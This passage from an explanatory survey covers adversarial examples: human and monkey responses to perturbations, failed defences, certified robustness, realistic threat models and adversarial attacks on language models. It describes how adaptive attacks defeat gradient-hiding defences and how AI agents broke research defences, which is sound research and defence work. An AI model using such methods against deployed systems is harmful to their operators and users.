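| Another object perturbed towards "cat", or towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points | The question sounds nonsensical |

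The third experiment is the most convincing. Participants answered differently about the same pair of pictures depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so they can't just have been choosing the sharper or more distorted one.

With a budget of 2 steps, people in the third experiment followed the perturbation on 52% of trials, while a network not used to make the perturbations followed it on 85.3%. The human figure is statistically reliable because there were many trials. If each participant saw the four budgets equally often, there were about 9,300 trials at this budget, and guessing would typically give a result within about half a percentage point of 50%.

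Asked to name the object in a single picture, participants made few errors even at 16 steps, so an effect of this size, though reliable, doesn't show that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. It also doesn't show that invisible changes can sway people's decisions outside the laboratory. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that someone could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy, but they tested only categories of objects. However, inattentive participants pull the average towards 50%, so the effect on attentive people may be somewhat larger.

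They conclude that people and networks respond to the same subtle statistics of natural images. Whether the effect occurs doesn't seem to depend much on the network's design. Perturbations from convolutional networks and from networks based on self-attention, which compare distant parts of an image directly, both influenced people. But when people compared the two directly, they found the self-attention versions more like the target class. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to prefer whichever version had stronger edges.

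The preference for edges suggests a more ordinary explanation, that an attack may slightly strengthen a contour people already use to recognise cats, much as attacks in the relabelling experiments leaked small amounts of robust features. The researchers had also designed the perturbations to survive rotation, resizing and shifting, and Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that such attacks often look more meaningful to people. The experiments therefore show that people respond to something in these perturbations, but do not show that they respond to non-robust features.

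### Guessing the network's answer

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports eight experiments in which a total of 1,800 people guessed what a network had called an image. About half the experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object. These are adversarial examples only in the broad sense.

In the first experiment, participants picked the network's label over a random one 74% of the time. For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers recalculated the results as average agreement, which gives a very different impression.

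| Images and choices | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Coloured static, 8 images | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, 9 digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Rendered 3D objects, 2 labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

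With 48 labels, a participant needed only two matches in 48 images to count as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would have met this threshold. None of the 335 people who did either version of this task agreed with the network on half of the images or more. Counting participants who score above chance is a fair way to test whether people agree with the network at all, but the degree of agreement should be measured by the share of images on which they match.

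Dujmović and colleagues then ran experiments to find out why people agreed with the network. When the alternative labels were random, people chose the network's label for 49.8% of the images, against 25% by chance. Agreement fell to 28.5% when the alternatives also fit the image. For example, the alternatives for a glowing orange curve that the network called a volcano were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. People had apparently been ruling out labels by colour and simple shape. The network, by contrast, had all 1,000 labels available and was more than 99% confident in its answer.

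Agreement between people and networks also depended heavily on the choice of images. Replacing one fooling image with another for the same category could take agreement from well above chance to below it. With newly generated static-like images, agreement was at chance overall and no better than chance for any single image. Images that fooled at least nine out of ten networks were no easier for people to interpret, although researchers often take transfer between networks as a sign that an attack has found something meaningful.

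Zhou and Firestone point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A classifier has to pick a label from its list, so "volcano" may mean only that the image resembles a volcano more than anything else on the list. This makes the network's answer less bizarre but doesn't explain its near-certainty.

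They also doubt that people could see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, and attribute this to the limits of eyesight and screens rather than to any difference between how people and networks recognise objects. That explanation is plausible for the panda, but Dujmović and colleagues point out that it can't account for every adversarial example, because changing an object's colour or pose also fools networks, and people can easily see those changes.

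### Why adversarially trained networks give more human-like attacks

Perturbations made with ordinary networks usually look like noise, while those made with adversarially trained networks often look meaningful because the gradients that produce them point towards visible features of other classes.

The earlier example of two normally distributed classes suggests why. The classes have centres at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), so the line between them runs mostly along the first direction. Ordinary training gives weights of 1 and 40, so the gradient points 83 degrees away from that line. An attacker who follows it crosses the boundary without getting much closer to the other class's centre. Adversarial training at the budget used earlier gives weights of 0.84 and 0.85, so the gradient points only 40 degrees away from the line, and following it makes the point more like a typical member of the other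 class. In photographs, the large differences between classes include shapes and colours that people can see.

This is only a linear example and doesn't show that people rely on the features that survive adversarial training. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested directly whether they do. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories. The largest L2 budget was 30, equivalent for images of this size to changing every colour value by about 20 steps out of 255.

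Perturbations generated with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When an adversarially trained network was used instead, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a real picture of the target category, with the same limit on perturbation size, had no such effect. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't seem to depend on brief viewing.

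Perturbations still had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second network trained in the same way. Networks adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3 produced the most effective disruptions, and those trained with a budget of 1 or 10 produced less effective ones.

These pictures may not fool anyone. If most people see a bird in what used to be a picture of a dog, perhaps the picture now shows a bird, and a network that labels it a bird is right. With changes this large, the usual assumption that the correct label stays the same may no longer hold. The result is still strong evidence about vision. Changes made using the ordinary network had the same size limit and almost no effect on what people saw, so the difference must lie in which features the two networks use.

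### Metamers

Adversarial examples reveal changes that affect a network's response but not a person's. Metamers, which are physically different inputs that a system treats as the same, can reveal the opposite. If a network responds identically to two pictures that look different to people, it is insensitive to something that people notice.

The robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues were nearly metamers, since the network used to make them responded to each one almost as it did to an ordinary photograph. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to vision and hearing, and concluded that artificial and biological networks are insensitive to different changes in their input. A network could therefore resist every small perturbation and still differ from human vision. *MAME*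 describes a method in which people's responses guide the search for metamers.

### Recordings from a monkey's visual cortex

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, attacked neurons directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. For each site, they measured

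sensitivity = average over images of [ largest change in response within the budget ] ÷ σ,

where σ is how much the site's response normally varies from one clean image to another. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare neurons with the units of a network.

Nobody can compute a gradient through a monkey's brain, so Guo and colleagues attacked a model of it:

1. Fit an adversarially trained network to predict the response of each site.
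2. Use projected gradient descent on the model to find perturbations that should change a site's response the most.
3. Show the monkey the clean and perturbed images for 100 milliseconds each, and record the real responses.
4. Retrain the model on those responses, and repeat the next day with new images.

After six days, the sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity must be at least this high, because the attacks relied on an imperfect model of them. The attacks were also still improving, and their effect with an L2 budget of 1, less than it takes to turn one black pixel white, grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days.

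With a perturbation budget of 10, Guo and colleagues could alter pictures from a site's least favoured category so that the site fired at 310 spikes per second on average, compared with the 216 its favourite category normally produced. The altered pictures usually didn't look like the favourite category.

This result may not conflict with the finding that people are harder to disrupt than adversarially trained networks, because recognition depends on many neurons together, and a change that strongly affects one may have little effect on the animal's decision. The monkey in this study only had to look at the pictures, so the study did not measure its decisions. Veerabadran and colleagues describe an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2020) that provides some evidence about decisions. Yuan's team used a model of a monkey's face-selective neurons to alter images towards a target category. Both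 people and monkeys responded as the model predicted, although the changes were easy to see.

Brains and networks could be equally robust but achieve it in different ways. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compared adversarially trained networks with networks whose units vary randomly in their responses, as neurons do. Both were more robust than ordinary networks, but by different mechanisms. In the noisy networks, the responses to clean and perturbed inputs overlapped, which made an attack harder to distinguish from normal variation. Too much noise reduced accuracy on clean inputs.

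### Real patterns or artefacts

A network may use a pattern that predicts the label well but means nothing to people. Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, asks whether scientists should study such a pattern as a fact about the world. He thinks the debate over non-robust features has been wrongly limited to two options, real patterns and random noise. He adds a third, the artefact, which is a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world.

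The best argument for treating these patterns as real is that human perception doesn't determine what is real. Many birds have four types of colour receptor and see differences in plumage that are invisible to most people. AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts how proteins fold, beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Buckner speculates that it may use complex patterns much like non-robust features. If so, a biologist who refused to use them because people can't grasp them would give up a lot of predictive power.

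He connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald anyone has seen so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why we predict that emeralds will stay green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped us to notice features useful for prediction. But Quine also expected mature sciences to outgrow our inborn sense of similarity, so his answer gives no reason to reject a feature just because people can't see it.

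The best argument for calling these patterns artefacts is that a pattern can predict well and still mislead. When an engineer approximates a sudden jump in a signal by adding up smooth waves, the result overshoots next to the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In a heart recording, it could help someone time the beats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

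This weakens the relabelling experiment's support for the first view, because an artefact could also predict the labels of ordinary photographs. Buckner recommends checking whether very different methods find the same pattern. Transfer between networks is a poor check, because networks trained in similar ways may share artefacts, just as every sum of smooth waves has the overshoot. People are a more independent check, and the small effects on their choices are some evidence that part of what attacks exploit is really in the images. These effects don't show whether the part that people don't respond to is also in the images.

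Buckner wants researchers to find out which network designs and training choices produce which features. Researchers have a precedent in image generators, whose pictures used to contain faint checkerboard patterns. Engineers traced these to the way the networks enlarged images, and could then reduce or remove them. If a non-robust feature also disappeared when researchers changed the network but kept the same photographs, that would be good evidence that the feature was an artefact.

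## Attempts to build robust classifiers

If researchers understood adversarial examples as well as engineers came to understand the checkerboard patterns, they should be able to build classifiers that resist adversarial examples. How well the proposed defences have worked is therefore a practical test of the theories.

Early attempts to build robust classifiers had a poor record. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and a year later they and Anish Athalye showed that eight more defences were weaker than claimed. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues put the number of peer-reviewed defences later shown to be ineffective at over thirty. This is probably an undercount, because the papers they cite for it cover about 34 defences and don't include the eight from 2018.

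Most defences use adversarial training, add a detector that rejects suspicious images, or process the image to remove the perturbation. Only adversarial training has held up well.

### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can look strong because it obstructs the attack used to test it. Suppose a defence is meant to remove small perturbations by rounding every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 17 before the image reaches the network. A very small change to a pixel almost never changes its rounded value, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent therefore never leaves its random starting point, and the network seems very robust.

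Rounding may help the attacker. The defence rounds a brightness of 100 to 102. If the attacker lowers the brightness to 93, within a budget of eight steps, the defence rounds it to 85 instead. The network then receives a change of 17 steps, about twice the attacker's budget. Rounding helped in Schmidt and colleagues' experiments because nearly all the pixels in their digits were far from the point where the rounded value changes.

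An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence. If a defence rounds pixel values, the attacker can keep the rounding when computing the network's answer but compute the gradient as if the rounded value changed smoothly with the pixel. The resulting direction is only approximate, but usually good enough. If a defence processes the image randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. If it includes a detector, the attacker can add the detector's score to the loss and fool the classifier and detector at once.

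Carlini and colleagues call hidden gradients the most common reason for mistaken claims of robustness. Training can hide a network's gradients without the researchers intending it. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained on one-step attacks reached 61.58% robust accuracy with a budget of 4/255. With a budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was still 84.89% but robust accuracy was zero, because the network had learned to resist the one-step attack, though not stronger ones.

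### When a stronger attacker does worse

One warning sign of a hidden gradient is that a white-box attack, which uses knowledge of the network's internals, succeeds less often than a black-box attack, which doesn't. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and use a black-box method, so the best white-box attack must be at least as good as the best black-box one. If transferred examples fool a network more often than a white-box attack does, the white-box attack isn't working properly. The attack is also failing if a network still seems accurate when every pixel may change by half the brightness range, because changes that large can turn any picture plain grey.

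RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks, and also records the result of any better attack that someone finds. One entry added a neural ODE block, a layer based on differential equations, to a network that other researchers had already made robust. The modified network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adding adversarial examples transferred from the original network, which an attacker can make without gradients from the modified one, reduced this to 64.20%.

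The table compares this addition with MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset.

| Addition and dataset | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, larger network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
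| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Every addition seemed to help under AutoAttack but left the network slightly less robust than before under an adapted attack. The additions may not do harm, since the original networks might also prove slightly less robust under further attacks, but there is no sign that they help. The leaderboard's organisers acknowledge that adaptive attacks are valuable but say that they take too long and can't be standardised, so they restrict the kinds of model they accept instead.

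### AI agents as attackers

Researchers have little incentive to design an adaptive attack for every new defence, since breaking a single defence isn't usually considered publishable. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, could do the work. They found 211 suitably different defence papers with public code, but could get the code to run for only 46. Outdated software and missing instructions caused most of the failures. These failures make most of the research's claims hard to check, though they don't show that the research was wrong.

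The benchmark contains 51 implementations from those 46 papers, plus 24 cleaned-up versions of known defences from a self-study course. An agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a fixed budget. It succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its clean accuracy. The agents worked in four stages:

1. Get the defended model to classify an image.
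2. Make its gradient available.
3. Run the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in the first round of tests, completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real implementations, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It failed on the other 20 at the first stage because of difficulties in running the code, before it reached the gradient. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library.

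In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025, a combination of agents broke 87% of the defences written as course exercises but only 37% of the real ones, which come from research code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newer Claude Opus 4 had similar success rates on the course defences (75% and 79%) but very different rates on the real ones (13% and 30%), so success on the exercises is evidently a poor guide to success on research code.

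The 37% figure doesn't mean that the other 63% of defences work. Some may be unbroken only because their code is awkward to work with. Even a perfect attacker might not score 100%, because a network can pass this test while still making many errors. On RobustBench, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, just over half its clean accuracy of 87.14%.

These results are also dated. In March 2026, the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That month, *Claudini* (2026) described agents that had devised attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Current agents could probably break more of the image defences, but nobody seems to have published a test of this.

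### The best robust accuracy so far

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench at an L∞ budget of 8/255 dated from 2024 and had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. An ordinary network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of zero. The network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, so the field gained about 30 percentage points in six years.

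That network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know how much of the remaining gap more computing power could close. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, which they had produced with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the formula

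loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the data grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Better artificial images reduce both B and E.

The formula indicated that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to train a network with 79 million parameters that beat the previous record-holder, which had 267 million, by about one percentage point with the same training compute. With high-quality images, the best use of extra compute is to increase the size of the network and the dataset at about the same rate.

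Their record network trained on 300 million artificial images and took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. They estimate that this would occupy 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years. An extrapolation over nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the curve. Still, the estimate is a strong reason to doubt that the methods of 2024 will solve even this small problem by scale alone.

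To find out why the curve levels off below 100%, three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the network had misclassified. They judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or changed it into something else. If people could label all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. A budget of 8/255 may therefore be too large for such small images, because the original label no longer always applies.

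The close agreement may be partly luck. Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the attack targeted the network rather than them, so 90.46% doesn't measure human robustness. Bartoldson et al. also propose removing the invalid images from the test, which raises their network's score to 79.49%. But they looked for invalid images only among the network's mistakes, so removing them could only raise the score.

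Progress on CIFAR-10 fits the theories that robustness requires more data and larger networks. By 2019 an entry that used extra unlabelled images had reached 59.53%, and nearly all the leading entries now use additional or artificial images. The theories about non-robust features and superposition haven't yet led to a comparable improvement.

Using more computation when running a model can also make it more robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports this for models that handle both images and text, but the benefit depended on how closely the attacked data resembled the training data. A little adversarial training increased the benefit.

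### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the model's answer. It would end the cycle of defence and attack, at least within that budget. The most widely applicable method is randomised smoothing, which works with almost any network:

1. Make many copies of the image and add separate random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
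2. Classify every copy, and answer with the class that gets the most votes.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower bound p₁ on the true share of the winning class and an upper bound p₂ on that of the runner-up.
4. Certify the answer within an L2 distance of

r = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)],

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. Suppose σ is 0.5, half the range from black to white, and the winning class has a probability of at least 0.9. The runner-up then has at most 0.1. The two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

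Randomized smoothing works because moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, where the winning class loses votes fastest, the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. If 90% of the cloud is on the correct side of that boundary, its centre is 1.28 standard deviations away, or 0.64 when σ is 0.5. The attacker has to move the image that far before the winning class drops to half the votes.

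The number of noisy copies sampled limits the radius. Even if 1,000 copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident only that the true share of copies with that label is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to about 1.9. Adding more noise increases the radius for a given share, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, so the share usually falls.

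A radius of 0.64 is also smaller than it sounds. On a CIFAR-10 image, it guarantees protection against an L∞ attacker who changes each colour value by just under three brightness steps, compared with the eight allowed on the leaderboard. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the same radius covers less than half a step per value, a change too small for an ordinary image file to store.

Other methods calculate the range of values that each unit in the network could take under any allowed perturbation, and follow these ranges from layer to layer. These methods need no sampling, but the ranges widen quickly because the calculation treats combinations of extreme values as possible even when they can't occur together. One small network on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at the standard budget, and the strongest known attack reduces its accuracy to 32.64%, so its robust accuracy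 is known almost exactly. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### Certification and security

*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) argues that such guarantees are easily misunderstood. A certificate shows only that the classifier's answer stays the same for similar images, not that the answer is right. A classifier that gives every image the same label would be certified on all of them and be useless. An adversarial example can also be certified if the attacker pushes the image far enough into the wrong class. The operator of a deployed system sees only the image that arrives, so they can't use a certificate to determine whether an attacker has already altered it.

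This is correct, but a certificate is still informative. If the certified radius is larger than the attacker's budget, the original image must lie within that radius, so the model would have given it the same answer. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker with a known budget. Their objection is strongest where nothing enforces a budget, as is usual outside a laboratory.

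Cullen and colleagues also object that a certificate for one norm may give little protection under another, and that certificates for small pixel changes don't generally cover rotated or shifted images. Many certified distances are too small to rule out perturbations that people can't see. An attacker who can read the certificates also learns where not to look for adversarial examples, so the researchers recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They worry most that a company will hear the word "guarantee" and neglect its other precautions.

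Cullen and colleagues accept that a partial guarantee is better than none, but they think false confidence could outweigh the benefit. They also think security decisions often fall to people who aren't specialists and may not understand the limits of these methods. They offer no evidence that certificates have made any organisation careless, so their claim about false confidence remains a prediction.

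### Language models

Many of the same researchers now work on language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2026) that the problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for image classifiers. An attack on an image classifier has a clear goal and a limit on how much it can change the image, since replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog wouldn't count as fooling the classifier. The developer of a language model wants to prevent harmful output whatever the input, so there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write. In some versions of the problem, the attacker may also retrain the model. People often disagree, too, about whether an output is harmful.

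Finding the worst attack on a language model is harder too. An attacker can nudge a pixel along the gradient but can't change a word by a small amount. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. Without a good automatic attack, defenders can't easily train against the worst case or test for it. Researchers often use a second language model to judge the outputs, and it also makes mistakes. Companies update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an experiment later.

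Rando and colleagues answer several objections, the most important being that newer models are clearly harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that most models still fail against determined attackers. Some suggest that extra filters around a model may be enough; Rando and colleagues reply that filters protect users but make independent testing harder. Others argue that blocking a harmful output should be easier than classifying every image correctly, since the model only has to avoid certain content. But the same content can be expressed in many ways, or divided among several harmless-looking questions.

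Perhaps the best objection is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones, so slow progress is to be expected. Rando and colleagues don't dispute that real problems matter, but they want each paper to state whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and they think the second aim needs narrow problems with measurable answers. CIFAR-10 is one such problem, and robust accuracy on it has risen substantially, though slowly, so the title of their paper is too strong if it means that progress on narrow problems is impossible.

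*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a similarly narrow problem for text. It used language models of different sizes as spam classifiers and measured how much adversarial training each needed to hold an attack's success rate to 10%. The compute required grew roughly as the model's size to the power of 0.6, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. As a share of the compute used to train the original model, the requirement fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. This trend is more hopeful than the one for images, although the target is easier and applies to a single attack. No model reached the target when the attack used in training was weaker.

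## Whether the standard test matches a real attacker

The 30-point gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 makes a deployed system safer only if its attackers follow rules similar to the leaderboard's. Gilmer and colleagues examined those rules in *Motivating the Rules of the Game*, the 2018 paper that describes the pirated boxing matches. They found well over fifty papers on defences that used nearly the same rules, with the attacker starting from a random image and staying within a perturbation budget. Many of these papers called small perturbations a security threat but rarely discussed a real system that someone might attack this way.

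The criticism applies only when researchers cite security to justify defences against small perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues exempt the older work on spam and malware.

### Five levels of attacker freedom

They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit, and looked for a plausible case at each level.

| Level | What the attacker may submit | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
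| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any change that leaves the content intact | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems normal to a person | A banned visitor in disguise, passing face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | An advertisement that a spammer sends as an image made from scratch |
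| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Gilmer and colleagues call these cases sketches, and the disguised visitor is hypothetical. Piracy and spam, however, are everyday problems.

For the top row, the researchers looked for a product or service where the attack would fail if anyone could tell the altered input from the original. They found many cases where a less noticeable change would help, because the attacker could deny the attack more easily or keep using it longer before anyone noticed. But an attacker who can't make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from a different input. For example, people watching a pirated match don't mind a cropped picture, and people who receive a spam image have no original to compare it with.

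An attack on a voice assistant matches the standard test fairly closely. An attacker might hide a command such as "unlock the door" in a television advertisement by making a tiny change to a clean recording, which would be hard to hear. But a short burst of meaningless noise might not arouse suspicion either. Hiding the command also matters only if the attacker must avoid alerting someone in the room and the device doesn't confirm the command aloud.

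This was an informal search by five people, and a convincing case may have turned up since. Even if one has, a norm would be a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes so many pixel values that the perturbation is large in any of the usual norms.

### Easier ways to get the same result

Gilmer and colleagues then took the examples that defence papers do mention and asked whether a sensible attacker would use a small perturbation. The most common example is a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing ones anyway.

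Other examples have similar problems. A driver with an adversarial number plate achieves little if a person reviews the photograph, whereas mud or a glare-producing spray would also stop the reviewer from reading the plate. If a cash machine misreads a cheque as a larger amount, a bank teller will catch the error when comparing the image with the transaction. Malware authors can rewrite a program in many ways, so they have no reason to take a random malicious file and change only a few of its features.

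These arguments hold only while an easier method is available to the attacker. They are strongest for the stop sign, because no improvement to a classifier will prevent people from knocking signs over.

### Submitting ordinary inputs until one fails

An attacker may not need a perturbation. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. The average number of tries is one divided by the error rate. According to the leaderboard's figures for CIFAR-10, an ordinary network misclassifies 5.22% of clean images, so the attack takes about 19 tries. Adversarial training made the network of Mądry and colleagues much harder to fool with small perturbations, but it also raised the error rate on clean images to 12.86%, so the attack takes about 8 tries.

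People attack models this way for fun. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter for pictures that had fooled Not Hotdog, a phone app that detects hot dogs, and found ones of a traffic cone, a granola bar and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume. Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog post about their paper, concludes that the first threat to consider is "an army of internet trolls trying all sorts of stupid things".

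The test-set attack requires an attacker who can try repeatedly and will accept any error. A social media site might prevent repeated attempts by banning a user after one prohibited picture. A thief trying to unlock someone's phone needs a specific error, which is to be identified as the owner.

The paper's five authors disagreed about what follows from this. The main text argues that a classifier that is wrong over a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack, so we should assume that a defence that raises test error makes a system less secure. Goodfellow dissents in a subsection under his own name. He thinks the volume of the errors is mostly irrelevant. Ordinary performance depends on how often errors come up, and security also depends on how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and use it against other models. For example, the fast gradient sign method produces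 a single point for each image, so its outputs fill no volume, yet most of them fool an undefended network.

The concentric spheres are a good test of this disagreement. The network misclassified fewer than one point in ten million, so a test-set attack would take more than ten million tries on average, while a gradient attack found errors reliably. As Goodfellow says, a very low test error therefore doesn't protect a model from someone who can compute gradients. But image classifiers make far more mistakes than this network, and their test error matters a great deal against an attacker with no expertise and plenty of attempts.

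### How common attacks must be

Goodfellow also objects to assuming that an attacker is never present or always present. He recommends weighing clean accuracy against robust accuracy according to the conditions a model will face. Suppose attackers supply a share p of all inputs. If a model has clean accuracy C and robust accuracy R, and a defence changes these to C′ and R′, then

overall accuracy without the defence = (1 − p)C + pR,

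overall accuracy with the defence = (1 − p)C′ + pR′.

The two are equal when (1 − p)(C − C′) = p(R′ − R). Here C − C′ is the clean accuracy that the defence loses and R′ − R is the robust accuracy that it gains, so the break-even share is

p = clean loss / (clean loss + robust gain).

If a defence lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 90% and raises robust accuracy from 0% to 60%, the break-even share is 5 / (5 + 60), or 7.7%. When attacks are rarer than that, the defended model makes more mistakes overall. The table applies the formula to two CIFAR-10 networks from the leaderboard, each compared with the ordinary network.

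| Defence | Clean loss | Robust gain | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5 points | 60 points | 7.7% |
| Mądry and colleagues' network | 7.64 points | 44.04 points | 14.8% |
| Best entry in April 2026 | 1.10 points | 73.71 points | 1.5% |

By this measure, defences have improved a lot, but the comparison favours the newest network, which is larger than the ordinary one and was trained on far more images. An ordinary network of the same size, trained on as many images, would probably have higher clean accuracy, which would make the loss larger.

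The result also depends on measuring the robust gain accurately. A defence called adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked version. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a graph by Harini Kannan, Alexey Kurakin and Goodfellow in which this defence breaks even when attackers supply 7.1% of inputs. The same month, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, used a stronger attack to reduce such a network's accuracy to 0.6%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found that the method may give some protection, but much less than its inventors claimed. If the true gain in the 5-point example were only 0.6 points, the break-even share would be 89%.

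The formula counts every mistake equally, although a successful fraud may cost far more than an ordinary error. If a mistake on an attacked input costs k times as much as one on an ordinary input, the robust gain in the formula is multiplied by k. With k = 100, the break-even share in the example falls from 7.7% to 0.08%.

Attackers can also try more than once. A model with 60% robust accuracy stops most single attempts, but someone who perturbs five different images has only about an 8% chance of failing every time, if the attempts are independent. The gain in robustness applies only to attackers who stay within the perturbation budget. The defence may do nothing to stop someone who crops the picture or runs a test-set attack, and its lower clean accuracy may even help them.

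### When a company should pay for robustness

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a similar calculation to advise companies. When all errors cost the same, their break-even condition is

A · p = z,

where A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is the clean loss. This follows from the formula above if every attack fools the ordinary model and the robust model is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attackers supply 1% of inputs, a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having.

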